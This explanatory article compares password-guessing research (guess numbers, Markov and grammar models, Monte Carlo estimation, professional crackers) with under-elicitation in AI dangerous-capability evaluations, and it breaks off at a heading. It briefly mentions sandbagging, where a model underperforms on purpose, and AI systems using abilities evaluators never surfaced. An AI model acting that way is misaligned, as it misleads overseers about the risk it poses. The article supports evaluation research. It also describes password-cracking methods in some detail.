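# Under-configured attackers in password research and under-elicitation in AI dangerous-capability evaluations

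## What do password-guessing studies and AI capability evaluations each measure?

Password-guessing research estimates how well passwords would withstand an attack. Researchers take a set of real or realistic passwords, simulate an attacker who tries likely guesses, and record how soon each password is guessed. AI capability evaluations measure the attacker instead. Evaluators give an AI model a harmful or risky task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. AI companies and governments use the results to help judge how much risk the model poses.

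Both methods underestimate risk when the testing is weak. A badly configured simulated attacker misses passwords that a skilled criminal would crack, which makes the passwords look stronger than they are. AI researchers call the equivalent problem under-elicitation, where a model given poor instructions or too little time fails at tasks it could have done and so looks safer than it is. Password researchers have compared their simulated attacks with professional ones and with a theoretical optimum, and their findings might help predict where AI evaluations go wrong. No study appears to have tested this directly, so the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures.

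### Guess numbers and the attacker behind them

Websites usually store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can hash a guess, look for a match and try again without being locked out after too many failures. *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate at 100 trillion guesses within hours for a fast hash function. At that point, a password's safety depends on how many guesses the thief needs, so researchers count guesses.

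A password's guess number is the number of guesses a given attack needs to reach it. If an attack tries 123456, password, iloveyou and monkey99, in that order, monkey99 has guess number 4 for that attack. Suppose four accounts have the passwords 123456, iloveyou, monkey99 and vK8#tq2L. The attack has cracked 25% of them after one guess, still 25% after two, 50% after three and 75% after four. The attack's guessing curve shows the share of passwords cracked for each number of guesses allowed. The guess cutoff is the number of guesses after which the researcher stops the attack. With a cutoff of three, monkey99 and vK8#tq2L are both recorded as "not guessed", although the attack would have guessed monkey99 on its next try.

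Before researchers used guess numbers, they often estimated password strength in bits of entropy, based on length and character types. In *Guess again (and again and again)* (2012), Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues tested that approach on 12,000 passwords that volunteers had created under various rules. Guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, assigned 30 bits both to passwords of at least 16 characters with no other requirement and to passwords of at least 8 characters that had to mix letters, digits and symbols and avoid dictionary words. In a simulated attack, a billion guesses cracked 9.5% of the long passwords and 1.4% of the complex ones. By the time the attack ran out of guesses, it had cracked 14.6% of the long passwords and 26.4% of the complex ones. A researcher who stopped at a billion guesses would therefore have recommended the complex rule, even though the long passwords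 were harder to crack for an attacker who could make many more guesses.

The order of guesses matters as much as their number. An attack that starts with monkey99 gives that password a guess number of 1, not 4. *A Canonical Password Strength Measure* (Panferov, 2015) concludes that strength is a password's position in the attacker's list, and so is a property of the attack rather than the password. Even if a password is a long random string, an attacker whose list contains only that string will guess it on the first try. Ruling out such a list because nobody would make it without inside knowledge requires an assumption about the attacker.

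In practice, the researcher chooses a password model, usually trained on leaked passwords, that decides which guesses to make and in what order. The results therefore depend on the researcher's choice, a problem Bonneau calls "evaluator dependency" in *The science of guessing*. Two research teams, three years apart, attacked the same set of passwords from the social network MySpace, and the later team was about 100 times more efficient simply because it had picked a better word list. When an attack does badly, it is therefore hard to tell whether users chose their passwords carefully or the researcher chose an unsuitable list.

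### A cyber evaluation, step by step

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model has to combine different skills over a long sequence of actions to complete it.

A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. In a common design called ReAct, the model reads the goal, writes out its reasoning and issues a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to a record, which the model reads before choosing its next step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold of this type for its main experiments.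 Once the record passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the model summarized the older part, and the summary replaced it.

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt at a task, so a model that rereads a long record at every step uses up its budget quickly. The budget was 100 million tokens in the runs of The Last Ones that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. The score is the share of the 32 steps that the model has completed when the attempt ends.

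Scores on this test have risen quickly. In AISI's tests with 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. A few months later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A score therefore describes one version of a model with one set-up, which the model's name alone does not identify.

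Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, scaffolding, compute and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the ability being tested.

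How much elicitation an evaluator should do depends on which attackers they have in mind. An amateur with a chat window can apply few of these techniques, while a well-funded group can apply most of them. One AI developer promises in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to match the resources spent on elicitation to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point and asked for more detail about the resources it assumed attackers would have. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the promise is.

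### Three quantities and two errors

Both fields deal with three levels of success, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

| Quantity | Password guessing | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success | Share of passwords that one configured attack cracks before its cutoff | Share of tasks or steps that a model completes with one set-up and one token budget |
| Success of the best real attacker | Share that the most skilled actual crackers would reach | The most that any actual misuser could get the model to do |
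| Ceiling | Share that an ideal attacker cracks within the permitted number of guesses | Best score from any permitted combination of prompts, tools, training and budget |

For passwords, the ceiling has an exact definition. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) defines $\lambda_{G,M}$ as the probability that an attacker using password model $M$ cracks a random user's password within $G$ guesses. The ceiling, $\lambda_G$, is the same probability for an attacker who knows the true distribution of passwords and guesses the most common ones first, so it equals the combined share of the $G$ most common passwords. If 3% of users chose 123456 and 1% chose the next most popular password, $\lambda_2$ would be 4%, and no attack limited to two guesses per account could expect to do better. Nobody knows the true distribution, but samples of passwords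 can be used to put statistical bounds on $\lambda_G$. The definition has to specify the number of guesses because brute force would find every password if guesses were unlimited.

The best real attacker is harder to observe. Blocki and Liu point out that a criminal's password model may be better than any public one. To approximate such an attacker, Ur and colleagues hired KoreLogic, a firm that recovers passwords for large companies, and counted its guesses. This is about as close as academic researchers can get, but one firm is still only a stand-in for the best attacker.

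AI evaluators have no equivalent of the true distribution of passwords. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited a model's abilities as well as possible. A model's best possible performance is well defined once the permitted set-ups and budgets are specified, but nobody can measure it directly.

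The gap between the measured success and the ceiling has two parts. Write $s(c,b)$ for the success of an attacker with configuration $c$ and budget $b$. Suppose the researcher used configuration $c_0$ and budget $b_0$, and the largest permitted budget is $B$. Then

$$\underbrace{\max_c s(c,B) - s(c_0,b_0)}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{\max_c s(c,b_0) - s(c_0,b_0)}_{\text{configuration error}} + \underbrace{\max_c s(c,B) - \max_c s(c,b_0)}_{\text{budget error}}$$

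Configuration error is the shortfall from using a poor set-up instead of a good one at the same budget, and budget error is the shortfall from stopping too early.

In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, a model with a crude scaffold solves 20 using 1 million tokens per task. With the best permitted scaffold, it solves 50 on the same budget and 70 on 10 million tokens per task, the most the rules allow. The ceiling is therefore 70, and the total shortfall is 50 tasks, 30 from configuration error and 20 from budget error. Now suppose the evaluator had kept the crude scaffold and raised only the budget, and the score had risen only from 20 to 25 because that scaffold could not make use of the extra tokens. The evaluator might then have wrongly concluded that extra tokens hardly help this model. Because the two errors interact, fixing only one can give a misleading picture of both.

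Real evaluators do not know the best configuration, only the best one they have found. Any configuration error they report is therefore a minimum.

Which level matters depends on the risk. For misuse, it is the level the best real attacker could reach. If that attacker could get the model to complete 60 of the 100 tasks, a measured score of 70 would be cautious enough but a score of 50 would be too low, wherever the ceiling lay. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse this way, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they think current evaluations very probably fall short. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own against human wishes. Such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out, so even the best human attacker is too low a standard for that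 risk.

### The change of roles

Password researchers use attacks to learn about the target, while AI evaluators use them to learn about the attacker. Password researchers can therefore vary the attacker. For example, they can run several attacks on the same password and keep the minimum guess number, which is the fewest guesses any of the attacks needed. AI evaluators keep the target fixed, giving every model the same 32 steps, so that differences in score reflect differences between models.

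But the attacker in an AI evaluation consists of the model plus the scaffold, prompt and token budget that the evaluator supplies. This creates a problem similar to Bonneau's difficulty with word lists. A researcher whose attack fails is inclined to credit the password, and an evaluator whose model fails to break into a network is inclined to blame the model, when either failure may be due to a bad set-up. Both mistakes are reassuring, and can lead an organisation to keep a weak password policy or a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

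If an attack performs poorly, a password researcher can replace the password model with a stronger one, because the subject of the study is the passwords. An AI evaluator is studying the model itself, and so can only improve how it is equipped, prompted or trained.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

If a model completes 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, then it can complete at least 22, even if it fails on later attempts. If it stops at step 9, it may be unable to go further, or it may have run out of tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues warn. It may also have lacked a tool or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the notation above, $s(c_0,b_0)$ cannot exceed the maximum over all permitted configurations and budgets, but it can be any amount below it.

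A guessing attack sets an upper limit on a password's strength, just as a capability evaluation sets a lower limit on a model's capability. If an attack guesses a password on its fourth try, the best attack would need at most four guesses. If the password survives 50 trillion guesses, that doesn't show how many an attacker with a better list would need.

Barnett and Thiergart state that AI evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a formal model, except that a cooperating AI would allow an upper bound. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also holds that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

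AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, which shows that they can solve it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these do not explain the failure, but a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result.

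Such a failure is still some evidence of a limit in the model. If evaluators try many good set-ups with large budgets and the score stops rising, a real limit becomes the more likely explanation. How much more likely depends on how close those set-ups came to the best possible one, which evaluators cannot observe. The lower bound also applies only to the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that test tasks stand in for real ones, and a model may do considerably better in the real world than under controlled conditions.

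## How does a password model produce a guess number?

Researchers use four main families of password model: wordlists with mangling rules, Markov models, probabilistic context-free grammars and neural networks. Wordlist tools guess in the order the user sets. The other models give each password a probability and guess the most probable first.

An invented example shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose ten passwords have leaked from a website: cat1 four times, cat2 twice, bat1 twice and tab twice. A researcher builds several models from this list and asks how soon each would guess bat2, which is not on it.

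### Wordlists with mangling rules

A mangling rule is a scripted change to a dictionary word, such as adding a digit. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a 1979 report by Morris and Thompson, and cracking tools such as Hashcat and John the Ripper still use it. Suppose the words are cat, bat and tab, and the rules are to leave the word alone, add 1 and add 2. If the tool applies each rule to every word before moving to the next rule, it guesses cat, bat, tab, cat1, bat1, tab1, cat2 and then bat2, so bat2 has guess number 8. If the researcher puts "add 2" before "add 1", the guess number of bat2 falls to 5.

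With real wordlists, a badly placed rule delays every rule after it by far more than three guesses. *Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a dictionary of 800,000 words. Adding every two-digit number to every word takes 80 million guesses, and trying both a capital and a small first letter doubles that.

### Markov models

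A Markov model builds a password one character at a time, predicting each character from the ones just before it. *Fast Dictionary Attacks on Passwords Using Time-Space Tradeoff* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2005) introduced Markov models to password guessing, using letter frequencies from English text. Later models learn their frequencies from leaked passwords.

The simplest useful version looks back one character. Two of the ten leaked passwords start with b, so b has a probability of 0.2 as the first character. The letter b appears four times in the list, twice before an a and twice at the end of a password, so the probability of a after b is 0.5. After a, the next character is t in eight cases out of ten. After t, it is 2 in two cases out of ten. Every 2 ends its password. Multiplying these gives

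$$P(\text{bat2}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.016$$

Ten strings have a higher probability than bat2 under this model, so bat2 has guess number 11. They include t1 and catat1, which fit the one-character patterns but are not on the list. The model gives tab a probability of only 0.004, although tab makes up a fifth of the list.

The final factor, the probability that the password ends there, comes from *A Study of Probabilistic Password Models* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2014). Without this factor, a fragment such as "passwor" would always be more probable than "password", because each extra character lowers the product.

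Looking back two characters instead of one raises the probability of bat2 to 0.05 and lowers its guess number to 5. Looking back three characters gives bat2 a probability of zero, because no password on the list has a 2 after bat, so the model never guesses it. A longer history makes predictions more specific but leaves fewer examples to base each one on.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives some probability to combinations that are missing from the training data. Ma and colleagues add 0.01 to the count of every possible next character. Across the 95 printable characters, this adds slightly less than one extra observation, whereas adding 1 to each count would often outweigh the real data. With smoothing, the three-character model gives bat2 a probability of about 0.0002. Ma and colleagues also tested backoff, in which the model uses a long history when the training data contain enough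 examples of it and a shorter one otherwise. Models with a long fixed history did well on the most common passwords but less well on later guesses. Backoff largely avoided this and performed best, though it ran about 11 times slower than a plain Markov model.

### Probabilistic context-free grammars

A probabilistic context-free grammar separates a password's template from the pieces that fill it. The template of bat2 is three letters followed by one digit, written L3D1. The password's probability is the probability of the template multiplied by the probability of each piece. Eight of the ten leaked passwords have the template L3D1, two of the ten letter groups are bat, and two of the eight digits are 2:

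$$P(\text{bat2}) = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.04$$

Five passwords are more probable than bat2, and bat, tab and tab2 tie with it, so its guess number could be anything from 6 to 9. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) give all tied passwords the lowest number, because they assume an optimal attacker could try them in any order. By that convention, bat2 has guess number 6.

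In the original design by Weir and colleagues, the leaked passwords supply the templates, digits and symbols, while a separate dictionary supplies the words. In their example, the template of three letters, a digit and a symbol has a probability of 0.25, the digit 4 has 0.60 and the exclamation mark has 0.65. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.0975 for three letters followed by 4!, and filling in cat and hat from the dictionary produces the guesses cat4! and hat4!. Each partly filled template is a mangling rule with a probability, so training on leaked passwords determines the order in which the rules are tried. In one series of tests, this approach cracked 28% to 129% more passwords than John the Ripper with the same number of guesses. Ma and colleagues later found that the grammar performs better when the letter groups also come from the leaked passwords, as they do in the bat2 example.

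The grammar treats the pieces as independent, so it gives a 2 the same probability after bat as after cat. It also gives zero probability to any template or piece that did not appear in its training data. In the example, it can't guess cat12 because no password on the list has two digits. Dell'Amico and Filippone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, trained a grammar on 10 million leaked passwords and tested it on passwords from the website RockYou. The grammar would never have guessed roughly a third of the RockYou passwords, however long it ran.

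The results for bat2 so far all come from the same ten leaked passwords:

| Model | Probability of bat2 | Guess number |
|---|---|---|
| Wordlist, "add 1" before "add 2" | None assigned | 8 |
| Wordlist, "add 2" before "add 1" | None assigned | 5 |
| Markov model, one character of history | 0.016 | 11 |
| Markov model, two characters of history | 0.05 | 5 |
| Markov model, three characters, no smoothing | 0 | Never guessed |
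| Grammar | 0.04 | 6 |

### Neural networks

Melicher and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next character of a password from up to ten characters before it. To score the password "bad", they multiply four of the network's probabilities: "b" at the start, "a" after "b", "d" after "ba", and the password ending after "bad". A Markov model's probabilities are multiplied in the same way, but they come from looking up how often each character followed a particular string. The network calculates its probabilities from 15.7 million numbers adjusted during training, and it can produce sequences that only loosely resemble those in its training data.

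This changes which passwords the network guesses early. It guessed passwords unlike any in its training data sooner than other methods did, but took longer to guess some that resembled dictionary words or appeared only a few times in training. The network took up 60 megabytes, compared with 1.1 gigabytes for the Markov model and 4.7 gigabytes for the grammar.

Unusual password rules are difficult for every family of models because few leaked passwords satisfy them. Only 2.6 million of the 105 million passwords in Melicher and colleagues' larger training set had at least 16 characters. They therefore trained the network on the whole set, froze its lower layers, which learn general patterns, and retrained the other layers on only the long passwords.

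Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MoPE* that a single model trained on all passwords neglects all but the most common structures. They sort passwords into groups by features such as length and the share of digits, and fine-tune a copy of a general model on each group. As the system builds a password, it combines predictions from the copies whose groups the password most resembles. Its cracking rate was 11.17% higher on average than that of the 2016 network, with gains from 0.52% to 38.80% across tests.

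### From a probability to a guess number

A computer can find a password's probability very quickly, but finding its guess number takes longer because that depends on how many other passwords are more probable. A person can list those by hand for bat2, but with a real model, a program has to generate every guess down to the target and sort them. Ma and colleagues needed about 24 hours to generate 10 billion guesses, but less than 15 minutes to compute the probabilities of all 10 million passwords in a test set. Melicher and colleagues estimated that generating more than 10 billion guesses from their network would take roughly 16 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, it would take more than 400 years to list the 100 trillion guesses that a thief can make within hours against a fast hash.

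Researchers have to compute guess numbers because probabilities are not directly comparable across models. A password with a probability of 1 in 32,768 might be one model's first guess and another's thousandth. When Dell'Amico and Filippone compared models, the probabilities of passwords at the same position in each model's guessing order sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

Their solution, Monte Carlo estimation, replaces the full list with a random sample. The researcher draws $n$ passwords from the model, so that each one tends to turn up as often as its probability implies. For every drawn password $\beta$ that is more probable than the target, the researcher adds $1/(n \times p(\beta))$:

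$$\hat{G}(\text{target}) = \sum_{\text{draws } \beta \,:\, p(\beta) > p(\text{target})} \frac{1}{n\,p(\beta)}$$

A password with probability $p$ appears $np$ times on average in $n$ draws. If each appearance gets a weight of $1/(np)$, each password ahead of the target adds 1 on average, so the sum of these passwords' weights estimates how many are ahead of the target.

Suppose a researcher draws four passwords, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Their weights are 25, 250, 2,500 and 25,000. A target with probability 0.00005 is less probable than the first three, so its estimated guess number is 25 + 250 + 2,500 = 2,775. A target with probability 0.000005 is less probable than all four, which gives 27,775. (The sum counts the passwords ahead of the target, so the exact guess number is one higher, which makes no practical difference at this size.)

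One draw supplies 90% of the larger estimate. If that draw had produced a password with probability 0.000004, which is less likely than either target, it would have added nothing, and both estimates would have been 2,775. Four draws are far too few for real use, but large samples have the same problem when the target is very rare.

The grammar from the earlier example shows why the method is right on average. Five passwords are ahead of bat2: cat1, with probability 0.36, and four others with probability 0.12 each. A single draw produces cat1 36% of the time and gives an estimate of 1/0.36, or 2.78. It produces one of the other four 48% of the time and gives 1/0.12, or 8.33. Otherwise it gives zero. The average is 0.36 × 2.78 + 0.48 × 8.33 = 1 + 4 = 5, the true count. Each password's probability cancels with its reciprocal, so each adds 1 to the average. Dell'Amico and Filippone's proof applies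 the same cancellation to any model.

They also proved that the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a sample 100 times larger cuts it to a tenth. In their tests, 100 to 1,000 draws were enough to find the right order of magnitude, and 100,000 draws reduced the error to around 1%. The researcher needs to draw the sample only once. After sorting the draws and storing the running totals (25, 275, 2,775 and 27,775 in the four-draw example), the researcher can look up each later estimate quickly. Stanek (2024), in *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, made the estimates slightly more precise by improving the sampling and faster by adding precomputation.

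The proof does not guarantee that any particular estimate is close. *Confident Monte Carlo* (Liu, Blocki and Bai, 2023) constructs two models that could almost never be distinguished using a sample of about a million passwords. One model reaches a certain password on its 81st guess. The other first tries about a trillion extra passwords, all so improbable that the sample would almost certainly contain none of them. The ordinary method would give both models the same estimate, with no sign of an error.

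Liu and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds that contain the true guess number with a chosen level of confidence. They do not present their two models as typical. In their tests on real leaked passwords, the ordinary estimates of the guessing curve were reasonable in most cases up to about $10^{20}$ guesses, but several were demonstrably wrong beyond that. Neither method works with rule-based tools such as Hashcat, which assign no probabilities, so researchers have to run through those tools' guesses or use separate estimation software.

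### Where the errors come from

Training data affect the guess number in every family of model. People with RockYou accounts often chose rockyou as their password, but few people elsewhere did, so a model trained on another site's leak would guess it too late. Adding data can also make a model's guesses worse. When Melicher and colleagues expanded their training set from 33 million to 105 million passwords, every method did worse against passwords from one web-hosting company. They concluded that the added data were a poor match for that site.

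The researcher chooses the smoothing, the history length and the rule order. In the bat2 example, changing the rule order moved the guess number from 8 to 5, and using a longer history either moved it from 11 to 5 or removed the password from the list. Smoothing put the password back, but its guess number then depends on the amount added to each count, which the training data alone do not determine.

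The guess cutoff affects probabilistic models and rule-based tools differently. Melicher and colleagues used Monte Carlo estimation to extend the probabilistic models to $10^{25}$ guesses, which they considered more than even a well-resourced attacker was likely to make. They had to run the rule-based tools in full, which produced only $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ guesses. Beyond that point, a rule-based tool's curve stays flat because the tool has no more guesses.

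### A precise guess number can still be biased

Monte Carlo estimation is unbiased in a narrow sense: its average result matches the model's own ranking. A real attacker may use a different ranking. Let $G_M$ be a password's guess number under the model, $\hat{G}_M$ the Monte Carlo estimate of it, and $G_A$ the number of guesses a real attacker would need. Then

$$\hat{G}_M - G_A = \underbrace{(\hat{G}_M - G_M)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(G_M - G_A)}_{\text{model error}}$$

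Drawing more passwords reduces the sampling error but not the model error. In the bat2 example, a million draws from the one-character Markov model would estimate the guess number as 11, with a typical error of about 0.01. An attacker using the grammar would need only 6 guesses, so the estimate would be almost twice too high for that attacker despite its precision.

A model's guess number for a single password can be too high or too low, because even a poor model may happen to guess that password early. Across all users, though, a model can at best match the ideal attacker. Tran and colleagues point out that if a model falls well short of this, a strength meter built on it will accept weak passwords.

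The model by Duan and colleagues cracked more of the test passwords than the 2016 network could, although the passwords were no weaker. For many of them, the older network's guess numbers therefore overestimated how many guesses a better-equipped attacker would need. This was model error, which a larger Monte Carlo sample would not have revealed.

Researchers can reduce the bias by running several models and keeping each password's minimum guess number, as Dell’Amico and Filippone recommend. This helps because models make different mistakes. Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020), in *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, found that different models often produced dissimilar guesses even when trained on the same data. In Melicher and colleagues' tests, the minimum across all methods beat the neural network, which was generally the best single method. But the minimum covers only the attacks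 the researchers ran.

The uncertainty about what an ideal attacker would crack is much larger than the sampling error in estimating what a given model would crack. Liu and colleagues could keep fairly tight bounds on a given model's results even at $10^{24}$ guesses, but Blocki and Liu's earlier bounds on the ideal attacker were already spreading apart at 10 million guesses.

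## How much do badly configured attacks overstate password strength?

Ur and colleagues were the first to compare researchers' simulated attacks with professional ones. Two popular cracking tools on default settings each cracked less than 3% of a set of complex passwords, while professionals cracked 44%. The gap came partly from poorly chosen guesses and partly from attacks that ended far too early.

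### Four sets of passwords and four automated attacks

The study used 13,345 passwords that online workers had created for earlier research. Ur and colleagues kept 4,239 of them for a separate experiment with the professionals and grouped the rest by the policy their creators had to follow:

| Set | Policy | Passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | At least 8 characters | 3,062 |
| Complex | At least 8 characters, including small letters, capitals, digits and symbols, and not based on a word in a cracking wordlist | 3,000 |
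| LongBasic | At least 16 characters | 2,054 |
| LongComplex | At least 12 characters, including three of the four character types | 990 |

Leaked passwords would have come from real accounts, but the professionals would already have known them, and no major leak contained passwords created under strict policies. As a check, the researchers ran the automated attacks on 30,000 leaked passwords from RockYou and Yahoo, and the guessing curves looked much like those for the Basic set. They had no real passwords to compare with the other three sets.

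The four automated attacks were a probabilistic context-free grammar, a Markov model with five characters of history, John the Ripper and Hashcat. All four drew on the same 19.4 million leaked passwords and dictionary words. John the Ripper applies one mangling rule to every word before moving to the next rule, while Hashcat applies every rule to one word before moving to the next word. In the earlier example with the words cat, bat and tab, bat2 is therefore John the Ripper's eighth guess and Hashcat's sixth.

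### Default rules that run out of guesses

John the Ripper's 23 default rules cracked less than 3% of the Complex passwords. When Ur and colleagues added 5,146 rules from a 2010 password-cracking contest, it cracked 29%. Hashcat has no official default, but many people use a rule set called Best64, which cracked about 2%. With the contest rules and 1.4 million rules from a professional password auditor, Hashcat cracked 30%. The wordlist stayed the same throughout. Ur and colleagues list eight earlier studies that used cracking tools in their default configuration.

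The attacks in these comparisons made different numbers of guesses. John the Ripper's default rules produced fewer than 100,000 guesses that satisfied the Complex policy, and Best64 stopped after about a billion, while the expert rules continued into the trillions. The defaults were more efficient per guess than the expert rules, but they ran out of guesses very early.

When compared at an equal count of a billion guesses, however, the grammar had cracked 20% of the Complex passwords, while John the Ripper and Hashcat had each cracked less than 3%, even with expert rules. (Another passage of the paper gives the same percentages for 10 billion guesses.) Hashcat was at some disadvantage because it could not skip guesses that broke the policy, but John the Ripper could skip them and did no better.

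| Attack on the Complex set | Guesses | Share cracked |
|---|---|---|
| John the Ripper, default rules | Under 100,000 | Under 3% |
| Hashcat, Best64 rules | About 1 billion | About 2% |
| John the Ripper or Hashcat, expert rules | 1 billion | Under 3% |
| Grammar | 1 billion | 20% |
| John the Ripper, expert rules | Almost 1 trillion | 29% |
| Hashcat, expert rules | Over 10 trillion | 30% |
| Professionals | 100 trillion | 44% |

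How much of the default Hashcat attack's shortfall counts as configuration error depends on which alternatives the comparison allows. If it allows any attack in the table, the grammar's 18-percentage-point lead over Best64 at a billion guesses is configuration error, and the further 24 points between the grammar and the professionals' final result are budget error. If it allows only Hashcat with different rules, nearly all of the gap between 2% and 30% is budget error, because the expert rules had also cracked less than 3% at a billion guesses. Yet a researcher could not have closed that gap by running Best64 for longer, because it had no guesses left. They would have needed more rules or a larger wordlist, which would have been a new configuration.

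The original 2009 version of the grammar is a clearer example of configuration error. Ur and colleagues tested an approximation of it on 350 all-digit passwords. The approximation cracked about half within 10 million guesses and would have cracked no more in 100 trillion, because its training data did not contain the remaining digit strings. The newer version gives unseen strings a small probability and kept cracking more.

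Comparing attacks by number of guesses also ignores the time and hardware needed to make them. In three days, Hashcat made a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) guesses on a graphics card worth about \$500. In the same time, the Markov model produced 10 billion on a \$10,000 server, of which only about 50 million satisfied the Complex policy. If a website uses a fast hash function, an attacker may therefore crack more passwords per day with Hashcat, despite its poor early guesses. If the hash function is deliberately slow, computing the hashes takes most of the time, so a grammar or Markov model has the advantage because it orders its guesses better.

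### What the professionals added

KoreLogic, the password-recovery firm, made more than 100 trillion guesses against each of the Complex, LongBasic and LongComplex sets. It cracked 44% of the Complex passwords and 33% of each of the other two sets. The best single automated attack cracked about 30% of Complex and a little over 20% of LongBasic. The firm did not attack the Basic set because the automated attacks had already cracked most of it.

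The professionals' advantage came late. On LongComplex, they trailed the automated attacks until past 10 trillion guesses. At about that point, an experienced analyst wrote new rules based on the passwords the firm had already cracked, after which the number of successful guesses jumped in all three sets. The firm had cracked very few LongComplex passwords before then, but it cracked about a third of the set between 10 trillion and 100 trillion guesses. Hashcat also kept cracking passwords beyond 10 trillion guesses, but without a comparable jump.

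To find out where the firm's advantage came from, Ur and colleagues had it attack the separate set of 4,239 complex passwords under different restrictions:

| Trial | Wordlist | Prepared rules | New rules during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers' | Any | None |
| 2 | Any | Those from the 2010 contest | None |
| 3 | Any | Any | None |
| 4 | Any | Any | Allowed after 100 trillion guesses |

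The firm's private rules helped it far more than its private wordlist did. The new rules the analyst wrote during the attack also had a large, immediate effect. A researcher who bought a bigger wordlist but kept the public rules would therefore have missed most of the professionals' advantage.

The professionals also had help that the automated attacks lacked. Long passwords were unfamiliar to them, so the researchers let them study half of each long set in plain text before they attacked the other half. They had also practised on the 4,239 complex passwords before they attacked the main Complex set. When Ur and colleagues added half of a set to the grammar's training data, the grammar improved on three of the four sets, most of all on LongBasic. Some of the professionals' lead on long passwords may therefore reflect better information rather than greater skill.

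### The minimum guess number as a stand-in for professionals

No single automated attack matched the professionals, but all four combined came close. To combine them, Ur and colleagues took each password's lowest guess number across the grammar, the Markov model, John the Ripper and Hashcat. By this measure, cracking 30% of the Complex passwords took just under 100 billion guesses, compared with almost a trillion for John the Ripper alone and over 10 trillion for Hashcat. After 10 trillion guesses each, the four attacks had together cracked over 40%.

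Up to about 10 trillion guesses, the professionals never did substantially better than this minimum and often did worse. The minimum is therefore a cautious estimate that tends to make passwords look slightly weaker than they were against the professionals.

The combination works because each attack misses passwords that another finds easily. John the Ripper guessed P@ssw0rd! on its 801st try, because swapping letters for similar-looking symbols is a common mangling rule. The grammar never guessed it, because it splits P@ssw0rd into P, @, ssw, 0 and rd instead of treating it as a variant of "password". But the grammar guessed Abc@1993 after 48,670 tries, and John the Ripper never did.

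An attacker cannot run "the minimum" as a single attack, because they do not know in advance which of the four methods will guess a given password first. But they could take one guess from each method in turn and reach any password within four times its minimum guess number. A factor of four matters little when guess numbers range into the trillions, although the computation needed to run the Markov model for that long would matter.

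The evidence for using the minimum as a stand-in is limited. Most of the automated attacks stopped at around 10 trillion guesses, which is also when the analyst's new rules began to help, so the study provides little evidence about larger attacks. It also compared the minimum with only one firm's results. That firm, KoreLogic, had published the contest rules that the researchers added to John the Ripper, so the automated attacks already contained some of its expertise.

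Researchers have nevertheless adopted the minimum widely. Ur and colleagues set up an online service that runs the attacks on passwords other researchers submit. More than 30 universities were using it by 2017, according to Melicher, Ur and colleagues in *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)*. *zxcvbn* (2016) presents a small password-strength meter and tests it against the best of four guessing attacks. The meter's estimates were accurate up to about 100,000 guesses. Duan and colleagues used the minimum in 2025 as an upper bound on current guessing performance, though this use doesn't establish how close the minimum comes to an ideal attacker.

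### Which conclusions survive a change of attack

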